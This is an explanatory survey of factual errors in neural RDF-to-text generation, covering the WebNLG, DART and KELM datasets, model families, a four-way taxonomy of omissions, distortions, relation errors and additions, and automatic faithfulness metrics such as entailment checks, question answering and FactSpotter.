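# Factual consistency in neural RDF-to-text generation: omitted, distorted and invented facts, and rewards based on information extraction

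## The task, the data and the models

RDF-to-text generation is the task of turning a set of facts from a knowledge graph into text that expresses them. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities. Most research on this task uses DBpedia, whose contents come from the structured parts of Wikipedia. *Denoising Pre-Training and Data Augmentation Strategies for Enhanced RDF Verbalization with Transformers* (Montella, Fabre and colleagues, 2020) points out that software can query such a graph easily, but people find its entries hard to interpret. A system that answers questions from a knowledge graph therefore needs a way to put the facts it retrieves into sentences. Neural networks now do this fluently, but they also leave facts out, garble names and numbers, link the wrong entities, and add information that the graph does not contain.

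### Triples, graphs and sequences

RDF, the Resource Description Framework, stores each fact as a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. In DBpedia the subject is always an identifier for an entity, while the object is either another entity or a plain value such as a date or a number. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Triples-to-Text Generation with Reinforcement Learning Based Graph-augmented Structural Neural Networks*, give an example with three triples about the American astronaut Alan Shepard:

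- (Alan Shepard, timeInSpace, 130170 minutes)
- (Alan Shepard, birthPlace, New Hampshire)
- (New Hampshire, bird, purple finch)

The reference text, which a person wrote to match these triples, begins "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire, the home of the purple finch" and ends "and spent 130170 minutes in space". That is about ninety days, but Shepard's two flights lasted about nine days in total, so the figure in the database is ten times too high. A faithful text still repeats it, because faithfulness means agreement with the input triples, whether or not they are true.

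Triples that share entities form a directed graph, with entities and values as nodes and relations as arrows from subject to object. Here, two arrows leave Alan Shepard. One leads to New Hampshire, and another arrow runs from there to the purple finch. Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, observe that a chain of triples favours a relative clause or a participle, whereas two arrows from one entity favour a pair of coordinated verbs or a new clause with a pronoun. The writer of the Shepard text mentioned the finch in an apposition to New Hampshire and joined the two facts about Shepard with "and". The writer also had to find words for "birthPlace" and "timeInSpace", name Shepard only once, and decide which fact should come first. Researchers call these choices microplanning. A verbaliser is free to choose the wording, but the text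 should express every triple and nothing else.

Most neural text generators take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, so the graph must first be converted into one, a step called linearisation. *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) adopts a scheme that lists the triples one after another, with one special marker before each subject, another before each relation and a third before each object. A variant in *Self-supervised Graph Masking Pre-training for Graph-to-Text Generation* (2022) also gives each triple a number for the distance of its object from the root of the graph, which would be 1 for the two Shepard triples and 2 for the finch. Any linearisation imposes an order that the set of triples does not have. It also splits nodes, so New Hampshire now appears twice in the sequence and the network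 has to infer that both occurrences refer to the same thing.

### WebNLG, DART and KELM

WebNLG is the standard benchmark, and few datasets for this task match text to data as closely. Gardent and colleagues wrote a program that drew connected groups of one to seven triples from DBpedia, favouring relations that tend to occur together, and crowdworkers put each group into words. For a single triple, the workers wrote a sentence from scratch. For larger groups, they merged the existing single-triple sentences into one text, which lowered the risk of misreading a relation. Other workers then answered three questions about each merged text, including whether it contained "all and only the information from the data". The researchers dropped any text that received three negative answers out of five on any one question, which removed 8.7% of the corpus.

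*The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes the first public competition on the data. The competition used 25,298 pairs of triple set and text, covering 9,674 distinct triple sets. Half of the test set came from ten DBpedia categories that also occur in the training data, such as astronauts and airports. The other half, called "unseen", came from five categories that do not, such as athletes and politicians. In the unseen half, 232 of the 238 subjects and 108 of the 159 relations never occur in the training or development data, so a system must express relations for which it has no examples.

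Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues moved those five categories into the training data for the 2020 edition, added companies as a sixteenth category, and cleaned about 5,600 texts (*The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*, 2020). The English training set grew to 13,211 triple sets with 35,426 texts. In the new test set of 1,779 triple sets, 28% come from seen categories, 22% concern new entities in seen categories, and 50% come from three new categories (films, scientists and musical works). "Unseen" scores from 2017 and 2020 therefore measure different things, and papers do not always make clear which version they used.

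*DART* (Nan, Radev and colleagues, 2020) is larger and more mixed, with 82,191 pairs split into 62,659 for training, 6,980 for development and 12,552 for testing. Its new material comes from Wikipedia tables. Annotators arranged the column headings of each table into a tree, so that a row about a football team yields triples such as (Amsterdam Admirals, STADIUM, Olympisch Stadion). The tables supply only about 12,000 of the pairs, but these have by far the most varied relations and give the dataset its reputation for breadth. Another 27,731 pairs come from WebNLG 2017. The remaining 42,462, more than half of the total, are restaurant descriptions from an older dataset with just seven relations.

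KELM differs from both in that a machine wrote its texts. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, set out to verbalise the whole of English Wikidata, another large knowledge graph. They first matched Wikidata triples automatically to about 8 million Wikipedia sentences, which produced a noisy corpus called TEKGEN. They trained a language model on TEKGEN and then briefly on WebNLG, and used it to turn some 45 million triples into the roughly 18 million sentences of KELM. Human raters gave a sample of 200 an average of 4.36 out of 5 for capturing the meaning of the triples. Every group of triples in KELM shares a single subject, so a model trained on it gets examples of branches but not of chains. For example, the fact about the purple finch could never appear in the same group as the facts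 about Shepard.

Researchers have mostly scored systems on these datasets with BLEU, which measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a generated text also occur in the reference texts and penalizes texts that are too short. The score runs from 0 to 100 and does not take the triples into account.

### Four families of model

The first neural verbalisers used the encoder-decoder design from machine translation. An encoder turns the linearised triples into a list of vectors. A decoder then produces the text one token at a time, and at each step attention weights the encoder's vectors by their relevance to the next token. In the early systems both parts were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, which process a sequence in order and carry a running summary from each position to the next. The baseline of the 2017 challenge, a network of this kind, reached 52.39 BLEU on seen categories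 and 6.13 on unseen ones.

Rare names are a large part of the difficulty, and that baseline already used the usual remedy, entity masking (also called delexicalisation). Before training, a script replaces each entity with a placeholder in both the triples and the text. Under the baseline's rules, Alan Shepard would become ASTRONAUT and New Hampshire BIRTHPLACE, and the network would learn to write "ASTRONAUT was born in BIRTHPLACE". A second script puts the names back afterwards, so the network does not have to generate names itself. But masking only works if the script finds the entity in the text, and the baseline looked only for exact matches, so it missed "noodles" in a text when the triple had "noodle". Shimorina and Gardent (2018), in *Handling Rare Items in Data-to-Text Generation*, give a harder example, a text that calls Barack Obama the former President of the United States. They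 compared masking with a copy mechanism, which lets the decoder choose at each step between a word from its vocabulary and one copied from the input. Copying needs no scripts, but it did poorly on items that were rare in the training data or absent from it. Combining the two methods gave the largest improvement.

Graph encoders take the graph as input without linearising it. In *Deep Graph Convolutional Encoders for Structured Data to Text Generation*, Marcheggiani and Perez-Beltrachini (2018) represented each entity and each relation as a node with its own vector. Each layer of their encoder recomputes a node's vector from those of its direct neighbours, with separate weights for incoming and outgoing links, so information travels one link per layer. In the Shepard graph, information about New Hampshire reaches the Shepard node in two layers, through the birthPlace node, while information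 about the purple finch takes four. On WebNLG categories seen in training, this encoder scored 53.5 BLEU against 52.6 for an LSTM, a difference no larger than the spread between the LSTM's training runs.

Pre-trained transformers changed the picture far more. A transformer relates every token of a sequence directly to every other, however far apart they stand. BART and T5 are encoder-decoder transformers that their developers first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, largely by having them restore passages with words masked or removed. Ribeiro and colleagues then fine-tuned both, which means that they continued the training on pairs of linearised triples and text. T5 in its large version, with 770 million parameters, reached 59.70 BLEU on the whole WebNLG 2017 test set, against 52.78 for the best graph encoder in their comparison. Almost all of the gain came from one half of the test:

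| BLEU on WebNLG 2017 | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best graph encoder | 64.42 | 38.23 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 64.71 | 53.67 |

*Promoting Graph Awareness in Linearized Graph-to-Text Generation* (2020) likewise puts pre-trained transformers far ahead of purpose-built graph encoders. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their models still scored well after training on shuffled entity and relation names, with no indication of which belonged together. They suspect that the models draw on similar facts from pre-training, which is an advantage only when the input agrees with what the models have already learned.

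The newest family consists of general-purpose language models such as GPT-5. These models have only a decoder, so they receive the triples as part of the opening of a text and continue it. Users don't change the weights but write a prompt with instructions and usually a few worked examples. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) chose as examples the training graphs most similar to the input graph. On the same test graphs, a fine-tuned T5-large scored 58.57 BLEU, Gemma-4-31B 53.74 and GPT-5 mini 51.94. Earlier models without examples had trailed by tens of points. Some of the remaining gap may be stylistic, because fine-tuning teaches a model to phrase things as WebNLG's crowdworkers did, and BLEU gives higher scores to text that matches their wording.

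### Training and decoding

Fine-tuned verbalisers of every family learn from essentially the same objective, the cross-entropy loss. For a triple set S and a reference text of T tokens, y*₁ to y*_T, Gao and colleagues write it as

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t^* \mid S,\, y_{1:t-1}^*)$$

Training lowers L. At each position the model receives the triples and the reference text up to that point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss depends on the probability of the token that the human writer used. If the text so far is "Alan Shepard was" and the model gives "born" a probability of 0.9, this position adds 0.11 to the sum; a probability of 0.01 would add 4.6. The objective therefore rewards predicting the exact next word of the reference. Probability given to an equally faithful continuation, such as "a native of New Hampshire", does not lower the loss.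 All tokens have equal weight, so a digit in the number of minutes counts as much as "the", and no term in the formula compares a finished text with the triples.

A trained model supplies only probabilities for the next token. The ideal output would be the text with the highest overall probability, but there are too many candidates to compare, so systems use a decoding method to choose the tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and never revises its choice. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel (three in the T5 experiments of Priyanka and colleagues), so a text with a less probable opening can still be chosen. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A temperature setting below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, and at 0 sampling amounts to greedy decoding. Agarwal and colleagues generated KELM by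 sampling from the five most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.5, while Priyanka and colleagues set the temperature of their prompted models to 0. Sampled texts vary from run to run and can include low-probability tokens. Self-critical sequence training, a reinforcement-learning method, uses that variation by comparing a sampled text with the greedy one.

### Information extraction, the reverse task

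Information extraction is the reverse task, turning text into triples. Given the Shepard reference text, a perfect extractor would return the three triples the writer started from. The same pairs of triples and text can train both generators and extractors, and Gao and colleagues used the same datasets for both. Extraction is still an unsolved problem. The 2020 WebNLG challenge included a text-to-triples track, and under its strictest matching rule the best English system reached an F1 score of 0.686, where 1 means that a system found every triple and returned no wrong ones. That system, from Amazon, identified the entities in a text and then looked up their triples in DBpedia. It can return only facts that DBpedia already holds, so it is of little use for detecting invented ones. Google's entry, a T5 model trained to write out the triples from the text itself, scored 0.675.

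## Four kinds of factual error

A verbaliser can depart from its input by leaving a fact out or by adding one. It can also garble a fact that it does express, either in the entities or in the relation between them. Small changes to the text about the astronaut Alan Shepard produce one error of each kind:

| Error | Definition | The Shepard text, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | an input fact or entity that the text does not express | "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire, the home of the purple finch." |
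| Distortion | an entity or value that the text mentions in a partly wrong form | "... and spent 130170 hours in space." |
| Relation error | a link between entities by the wrong relation, in the wrong direction or with the wrong partner | "Alan Shepard died in New Hampshire ..." |
| Addition | a statement that the input does not support | "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire in 1923 ..." |

The omission in the table is close to a real output. A model trained by Gao and colleagues described Shepard's birthplace and its bird but left out his time in space. Their examples also include several relation errors. For a triple with the relation "has to its southeast", one output placed Carroll County "to the southwest" of Adams County. Another gave the elevation of Antioch, California, as its area. In a third, the Atatürk monument in Izmir "is ahmet davutoglu", whom the triples name as Turkey's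 leader. The next sentence of that output correctly called Davutoğlu the leader of Turkey, so a text can contain both a correct fact and a relation error about the same entity.

### Faithfulness and truth

The last text in the table is true, since Shepard was born in 1923, but it is unfaithful because no triple gives his year of birth. A model that corrected the inflated figure of 130170 minutes would also make an error.

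Faille (2023), in *Data-Based Natural Language Generation*, gives three reasons for judging a text by its triples alone. First, the task is to express only the content of the graph. Second, checking truth requires a source of world knowledge, which is costly and sometimes impossible to get. Third, accepting true additions means relying on what the model learned in pre-training, over which developers have very little control. The third reason probably matters most in practice. A model that adds the right year of birth for Shepard may add a wrong one for a less famous astronaut, and the two sentences will look equally trustworthy.

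A model can look faithful while writing partly from memory if the input is true and familiar. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, therefore also tested systems on triples with switched entity names and on triples about fictional entities. If a triple gives Ohio as Shepard's birthplace, a faithful text does too, even if that is false. According to an automatic judge, a prompted Llama 3.3 added unsupported facts to 21% of its texts about switched entities, compared with 3% for the factual originals.

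### Where the lines blur

Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, fine-tuned BART on WebNLG and hired three students to label each input entity as mentioned, omitted or distorted in the output. In one graph, Nurhan Atasoy has two residences, Istanbul and Turkey. The generated text has "Istanbul based" but doesn't mention Turkey, so the annotators marked Turkey as omitted. Most readers know that Istanbul is in Turkey, but none of the triples includes that fact. If general knowledge could make up for omissions, it could also support additions, and "born in 1923" would count as faithful.

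However, labelling entities can miss omitted facts. The text "Alan Shepard spent 130170 minutes in space. The purple finch is the bird of New Hampshire." contains all four entities and values but omits the fact that Shepard was born in New Hampshire. The annotators had instructions to ignore the logic of a text and look only for the entities, so they would find no omission here. They would also miss relation errors.

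Relations raise a different problem because their names in DBpedia are short and the writer has to interpret them. Priyanka and colleagues report that automatic judges objected to "plays for" as a rendering of "club", "official language" for "language", and "county seat" for "largest city". One possible test is to ask whether the triple could be true and the sentence false. This is possible in all three cases, because a club also has coaches, a country can have languages without official status, and the largest city of a county need not be its seat. The last case is a relation error, since it replaces one relation with another.

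But many human-written texts would fail the same test. One WebNLG reference text renders the relation "currency" as "the official currency of turkey". Even the Shepard reference text fails, because it calls New Hampshire "the home of the purple finch", whereas the triple presumably records the official state bird. A strict annotator would have to mark errors in the models' training texts. It seems more sensible to consider how much a rendering adds to the triple. "Plays for" adds almost nothing if the subject is an active footballer, while "official language" adds a legal claim.

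A generated name can be slightly wrong or unrecognisable. The annotators in Faille and colleagues' study accepted "Cremazie station", without its accent, as a mention. The names they classed as distortions include "Lee Lee-hak" for Lee Jae-hak, "Lionsburg" for Lionsgate, "St Louis, Mississippi" for St. Louis, Missouri, and "Guran Ataturk" for Nurhan Atasoy. Faille and colleagues describe distortions as partial omissions or hallucinations, but at some point a partial omission becomes a complete one. A reasonable place to draw the line is where a reader can no longer tell who or what the text is about. "Alan Shepherd" is then a distortion, while "Guran Ataturk" is an omission plus an addition, because no reader would recognise Atasoy from it.

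*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) uses a more mechanical rule. It classes a triple as "incorrect" if the text gets one of its three parts wrong or swaps its subject and object, and as "omitted" if two or more parts are wrong. "Confucius was born in Korea" is an incorrect version of a triple that gives Shandong as the birthplace, while "Berlin is the capital of Germany" omits the triple that gives Paris as the capital of France. Annotators can apply this rule without guessing what a reader would recognise, but a name with one wrong syllable and an entirely different name can end up in the same class.

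The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to whether it counts as a distortion. In their instructions, Faille and colleagues accept "125 m" for 125800 mm, although 126 m would be closer, but they list "1996" for 1997 as a distortion, although its relative error is more than ten times smaller. People routinely round measurements such as lengths, whereas a year identifies one particular year. Telephone codes are identifiers too, and Faille cites a text that gives San Francisco's area code as 657 instead of 628. For Shepard, "about 130,000 minutes" or "ninety days" would be a fair rounding of the input, but "130170 hours" would be wrong because the unit has changed, even though every digit is correct.

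### Other names for the same errors

Papers on the subject rarely use the same terms. Some of their categories cover two of the four errors, while others are missing altogether. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025) consider only omissions and additions in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) distinguishes facts that contradict the data from facts that the data cannot confirm.

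| Source | Omission | Distortion | Relation error | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | information missing | none | misattribution | none |
| Faille and colleagues | omission | distortion | none | hallucination |
| Soto Martinez and colleagues | omission | omission and addition | omission and addition | addition |
| Lango and Dušek | omission | minor hallucination | major hallucination | major hallucination |
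| *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation* | none | incorrect fact | incorrect fact | not checkable |
| Efimov-Zhang and colleagues | omitted | incorrect | incorrect | extra |
| Priyanka and colleagues | omission | entity corruption | contradiction | unsupported elaboration |

The match is approximate in several places. Gao and colleagues use "misattribution" to mean that a relation has the wrong subject or object in the text. They have no term for a misspelt name, perhaps because they masked entities on WebNLG and a script filled in most names. They also have no term for an added fact, which masking does not explain. Faille and colleagues define hallucination but annotated only omissions and distortions.

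Lango and Dušek sort hallucinations by severity, counting a typo in a name as minor and an unsupported fact as major. They have no separate category for relation errors, but these should count as major because they produce statements that the data doesn't support. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation* uses a language model to mark the wrong words in a text, so it cannot record omissions, which leave no words to mark. It also separates incorrect facts from uncheckable ones, much like an older distinction that Faille takes from the literature between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the input, and "extrinsic" ones, which have no basis in it.

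The WebNLG competitions also changed their criteria, which Soto Martinez and colleagues list. In 2017, human raters answered one general question about meaning. In 2020, they scored relevance (no relations from outside the data), correctness (the right subjects and objects) and coverage (no missing relations). In 2023, they answered yes or no on additions and omissions. For omissions, they judged whether the text expressed every element "in full", so a garbled name could count as an omission, although in 2020 it would have lowered the correctness score.

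### How the definition changes the count

Faille gives an example with four triples about Lady Anne Monson. Monson was born in Darlington, was born in the Kingdom of England, was born on 1 January 1726, and resided in India. The generated text gives England as the birthplace, 1 January 1826 as the date of birth and Germany as the place where Monson lives. Three ways of counting give three totals:

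| What the annotator counts | Errors in the Monson text | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Entities and values, as Faille does | Darlington and India omitted, date distorted, Germany added | 4 |
| Triples, with a class for incorrect ones, as Efimov-Zhang and colleagues do | Darlington omitted, date and residence incorrect | 3 |
| Triples, as omissions and additions only, as Soto Martinez and colleagues do | Darlington, date and residence omitted, wrong date and wrong residence added | 5 |

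A study that reports the share of texts with at least one error would count this text once. Proportions depend less on the counting rule than totals do. Under both triple-based rules, one of the three statements in the text is correct, and the text correctly expresses one of the four input triples.

In real annotations, too, the error rate depends on which errors are counted. Faille and colleagues had annotators check 3,440 texts that BART generated from WebNLG test graphs. The annotators found an omission in 62% of the texts, and counting distortions as well raised the share with an error to 93%. The researchers had selected texts in which a program had detected a missing entity, so these percentages are not BART's overall error rates. In the human evaluation by Lango and Dušek, 40% of BART's texts had a major hallucination and 22% a minor one. BART's hallucination rate is therefore 40%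 if typos don't count, and between 40% and 62% if they do, depending on how many texts had both kinds.

The definition can also decide which system looks better. Priyanka and colleagues examined texts by a fine-tuned T5-large and by Nemotron-3-Ultra, a prompted model, for the same 110 graphs. Not counting omissions, they found unfaithful content in 14 of T5's texts and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of Nemotron's errors were unsupported elaborations, so without that category T5 had ten unfaithful texts and Nemotron had none.

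Additions are also the category on which people agree least. For the restaurant dataset that supplies over half of DART, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues report that human annotators' agreement on the label "added" was 0.104, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A small difference in additions between two systems may therefore reflect who did the annotating.

### Which errors matter most

Which kind of error is worst depends on how people use the text. In question answering, it is a relation error or a distortion in the requested fact, because the user receives a wrong answer in a fluent sentence. If the system omits the fact, the user at least notices that the question has not been answered. In a summary of a patient's or a company's record, omission is worse, because readers usually cannot see the triples and so cannot tell that an allergy or a debt is missing.

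In a synthetic training corpus such as KELM, a single omission does little harm, since other sentences may contain the fact. Relation errors and additions are worse, as a language model trained on the corpus may learn them as facts. Omissions also become serious if developers use the corpus to train verbalisers, because these models may learn to skip part of their input.

Users disagree most about additions that are true but missing from the input. A casual reader may welcome Shepard's year of birth, but an editor who must trace each statement to a database entry has to look it up or delete it. Additions are also riskier when the database is newer than the model's training data. If a footballer has just changed clubs, the model may add the old club even though a triple correctly names the new one.

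## Measuring whether a text matches its triples

Checking texts by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. BLEU doesn't use the triples, so an unfaithful text can score higher than a faithful one. Suppose the input is the two triples about Alan Shepard's birthplace and its bird, and the only reference text is "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire, the home of the purple finch."

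| Generated text | Faithful | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "Alan Shepard was buried in New Hampshire, the home of the purple finch." | no | 80 |
| "The purple finch is the bird of New Hampshire, where Alan Shepard was born." | yes | 30 |

The first text has one wrong word. If punctuation marks count as tokens, it shares 14 of its 15 tokens and 8 of its 12 four-token sequences with the reference. The second expresses both triples, but only one of its 13 four-token sequences, "Alan Shepard was born", occurs in the reference. WebNLG has between two and three references per triple set on average, which reduces this mismatch between overlap and accuracy but does not remove it.

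*Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2021) includes cases from the 2020 WebNLG challenge. One system placed a Mississippi infantry monument in Cumberland County, but in the triples the monument is in Adams County and Cumberland is only the county to the north. The text scored 44.59 BLEU, close to the averages of 45 to 54 for several of the leading systems. Newer metrics such as BERTScore and BLEURT use neural networks to compare meanings rather than exact words, and PARENT also counts words from the input, but all three normally need reference texts.

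### Precision and recall over triples

A direct measure compares the facts in the text with the facts in the input. If S is the set of input triples and T the set of facts that the text states, Soto Martinez and colleagues define

$$P = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision P is the share of the text's facts that the input supports, and recall R is the share of the input's facts that the text expresses. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high. For example, the input might be all three Shepard triples and the output "Alan Shepard was born in New Hampshire in 1923 and spent 130170 minutes in space." The text contains three facts, two of which are in the input. It adds the year of birth and omits the purple finch.

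| Text for the three Shepard triples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the finch and adds the year of birth | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Only omits the finch | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Only adds the year of birth | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| Has "died in" for "was born in" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The first and last rows have the same scores because a relation error counts as both an omission and an addition. Precision and recall are of little use alone, because a text that states only one fact, and states it correctly, has perfect precision, while a text that expresses every triple has perfect recall even if it also contains many invented facts.

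No program can read T directly from a text, so every measure below estimates precision, recall or both. Researchers judge these estimates by their correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves, while Spearman's compares only their order. Most studies use the ratings of meaning from the 2017 WebNLG challenge, which cover 2,230 texts on a three-point scale.

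### Matching entities

Missing entities are the easiest errors to detect automatically. The detector of Faille and colleagues first runs an entity linker, which connects names in the text to database entries. It then compares short sequences of words with the names and synonyms of the input entities, and accepts a match if they differ in at most about 40% of their characters. It also converts dates to a standard format and assigns each pronoun to an entity, by default the one at the root of the graph. The score is the share of input entities that the detector finds in the text. In a test on 25,173 texts with hand-marked entities, it found mentions with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.74.

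Faille and colleagues applied the detector to 25 systems from the 2017 and 2020 challenges. In 2020, the share of texts with at least one undetected entity ranged from 3% to 51%, with a median of 10%. Five of the eight systems with the highest BLEU scores were in the lower half by this measure. But when the researchers checked samples by hand, they found many of the entities reported missing. False alarms made up 100% of the reports for RALI, the system with the best score, and 81% for Huawei's, which came third, but only 13% for ORANGE, which came second to last. Because false alarms are so common for some of the best systems, the measure can identify a bad system but cannot rank the good ones.

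For the 822 texts from 2017 with at least one undetected entity, the Pearson correlation between entity scores and human ratings was 0.66. For the 470 such texts from 2020, it was between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on the criterion. The detector cannot detect wrong relations. Faille and colleagues examined 41 texts with the lowest human rating but almost complete entity scores, and found that 25 contained every entity but had some other error, usually in the relation. The detector can also accept distorted names, such as "Lee Lee-hak" for Lee Jae-hak, which differs in two of eleven characters, well within the tolerance.

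Running the detector in reverse, to look for entities that are in the text but not in the input, catches some additions. A manual check confirmed invented entities in 288 of ORANGE's 1,779 texts. This method would miss an addition that involves only input entities.

### Extracting facts from the text

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, used an extractor to check relations as well. Their systems wrote summaries of basketball games from tables of statistics. The extractor pairs each player, team or city with each number in the same sentence, and a classifier then assigns the pair a relation, or none. From a sentence reporting that the Hawks beat the Miami Heat 103 to 95, the extractor should return (Miami Heat, points, 95).

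The classifier learns from the same tables and summaries as the generators, without hand-made labels. If the table gives Rodney McGruder 5 assists and 5 rebounds, a mention of McGruder with the number 5 could mean either, so the training loss treats either label as correct.

Wiseman and colleagues measure precision as the share of extracted facts that also occur in the table, and call this score relation generation. They compared the extracted facts with those from the human-written summary instead of computing recall against the table, because a summary is supposed to select from the table's 628 or so entries. Later work on basketball summaries, including *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019), adopted the same scores. In RDF-to-text generation the text should express every triple, so recall can also be measured against the input.

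The extractor ranked the systems very differently from BLEU. A simple system that inserted numbers into fixed sentences had a precision of 99% but a BLEU score of only 6.8, while the best neural system had a precision of 72% and a BLEU score of 14.5. Human raters' counts of supported and contradicted facts broadly matched the extractor's results for the neural systems.

Extraction can catch all four kinds of error and show which fact is wrong, but the extractor makes mistakes of its own. Wiseman and colleagues' extractor was over 90% accurate but found only about 60% of the facts present, and a fact the extractor misses looks like one the text omitted. Even on the human-written summaries, its precision score was 92%. The problem is worse for WebNLG, which has hundreds of relations. With Google's extractor from the 2020 challenge and the strictest matching rule, even human-written texts would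 score only about 0.68 on average. The extractor also returns only the kinds of relation it has learned, so it would probably miss an invented claim such as calling Shepard "a national hero".

### Textual entailment in both directions

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A model for this task gives probabilities for three answers: the hypothesis follows (entailment), it contradicts the premise, or neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used an existing model of this kind without further training. Their method has three steps:

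1. A template turns each triple into a sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub."
2. To find omissions, the model takes the generated text as premise and each of these sentences in turn as hypothesis. If entailment is not the most probable answer, the triple counts as omitted.
3. To find additions, it takes all the sentences together as premise and the whole text as hypothesis.

In one example, the triples describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The probability that this text entails "Blue Spice is a pub" was only 0.04, so the pub counts as omitted. The text also failed the reverse test, which checks whether the triples entail the text, because no triple mentions children. A relation error should fail both tests. The method identifies the missing triple when there is an omission, but for additions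 it reports only that the text contains at least one, not where it is.

Dušek and Kasner tested the method on the 2,230 WebNLG texts, counting a text as correct if its average human rating was at least 2.5 out of 3. The method agreed with the raters on 77.5% of the texts, and its confidence had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with their ratings. METEOR, an older word-matching score that accepts synonyms but needs reference texts, had a correlation of 0.73 on the same data.

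Dušek and Kasner then examined 100 disagreements. The human rating was right in 51 cases and the program in 42, while the other 7 were unclear or wrong on both sides. Some raters had marked down faithful texts for clumsy wording. If the program was right whenever it agreed with the raters, its true accuracy would be about 87%. Many of the program's mistakes came from the templates. For the language of the novel *Aenir*, the template produced "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", and the model classed the correct text "aenir is written in english" as containing an addition.

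### Asking questions

A faithful text and its triples should give the same answers to the same questions. FEQA, a 2020 measure for summaries, generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the source document. This tests precision but not recall, because none of the questions are about facts the summary leaves out. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) generates questions from the text and looks for the answers in the triples, and also does the reverse.

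Question-answering models learn from text, and there were no suitable questions for training them on triples. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore had a model write questions about the reference texts in WebNLG and paired each question and its answer with the triples instead of the text. On these pairs they trained one model to ask questions about triples and another to answer them. The final score is the average similarity between expected and predicted answers, measured with BERTScore, so "French" can get credit where the data has "France".

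In one example, the triples are about James Craig Watson, who discovered the asteroid 101 Helena and died of peritonitis. A garbled output mentions a "james patson" who "died in california". The question "Where did james patson die?" has no answer in the triples and scores 0. For a correct text, the question "Who discovered 101 helena?" scores 1.

On 2,000 WebNLG texts, Data-QuestEval had a Pearson correlation of 0.735 with the human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.640 for PARENT and 0.514 for BLEU. A version that compared the text with a reference instead of the triples reached 0.710, so the triples were a slightly better standard than a human-written text. However, the measure only checks what the questions cover, so it cannot detect the omission of the purple finch if no question is about it. Soto Martinez and colleagues add that generating the questions is slow and that some are unrelated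 to the input.

### FactSpotter

*FactSpotter* (Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu, 2023) trains a small classifier to decide whether a text expresses a given triple. The correct examples come unchanged from datasets such as WebNLG. A program creates the incorrect ones, usually by altering the triple. For instance, the triple might name Simone de Beauvoir as the author of *The Myth of Sisyphus* while the text names Albert Camus. In a tenth of cases, the program deletes words from the text instead. The classifier was right on 95% of such text-triple pairs from the WebNLG 2020 test set, although real errors are messier than these artificial ones.

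The score of a text is the average probability over its input triples. This estimates only recall, so a text that expresses every triple but also adds invented facts can still get the maximum score.

Even so, FactSpotter's average scores for the 16 systems of the 2020 challenge had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the human ratings of relevance, the criterion that concerns additions, compared with 0.56 for BLEU. FactSpotter's correlation is probably high because the systems that omitted the most facts also added the most, since the human ratings of coverage and relevance correlated at 0.93. A high correlation across systems therefore does not prove that a measure detects the error being rated.

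The correlations were much lower for individual texts. Within the output of a single system, they averaged 0.65 for meaning in 2017 and between 0.37 and 0.40 for the three factual criteria in 2020. BLEURT's correlations were as high or higher in nearly all of these cases. The low correlations are partly due to inconsistent ratings, since agreement among the 2020 annotators on the factual criteria was only 0.19 to 0.28 (1 would be perfect).

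Zhang and colleagues also used the classifier during decoding, without retraining the generator. At each step, they add a term to the log-probability of every candidate token:

$$\log P'(y_t) = \log P(y_t \mid S, y_{1:t-1}) + \lambda \sum_{j} \bigl(1 - p_j(y_{1:t-1})\bigr) \log p_j(y_{1:t})$$

Here p_j is the classifier's probability that the text so far expresses triple j, and λ is a weight, set to 0.15. The factor in brackets is close to 0 for triples that the text already expresses, so only the missing ones influence the choice. Suppose p_j is 0.1 and one candidate token would raise it to 0.6, while another would leave it unchanged. The first then gains a factor of about 1.27 over the second, which is enough to decide between two almost equally likely tokens but not to make an implausible one win.

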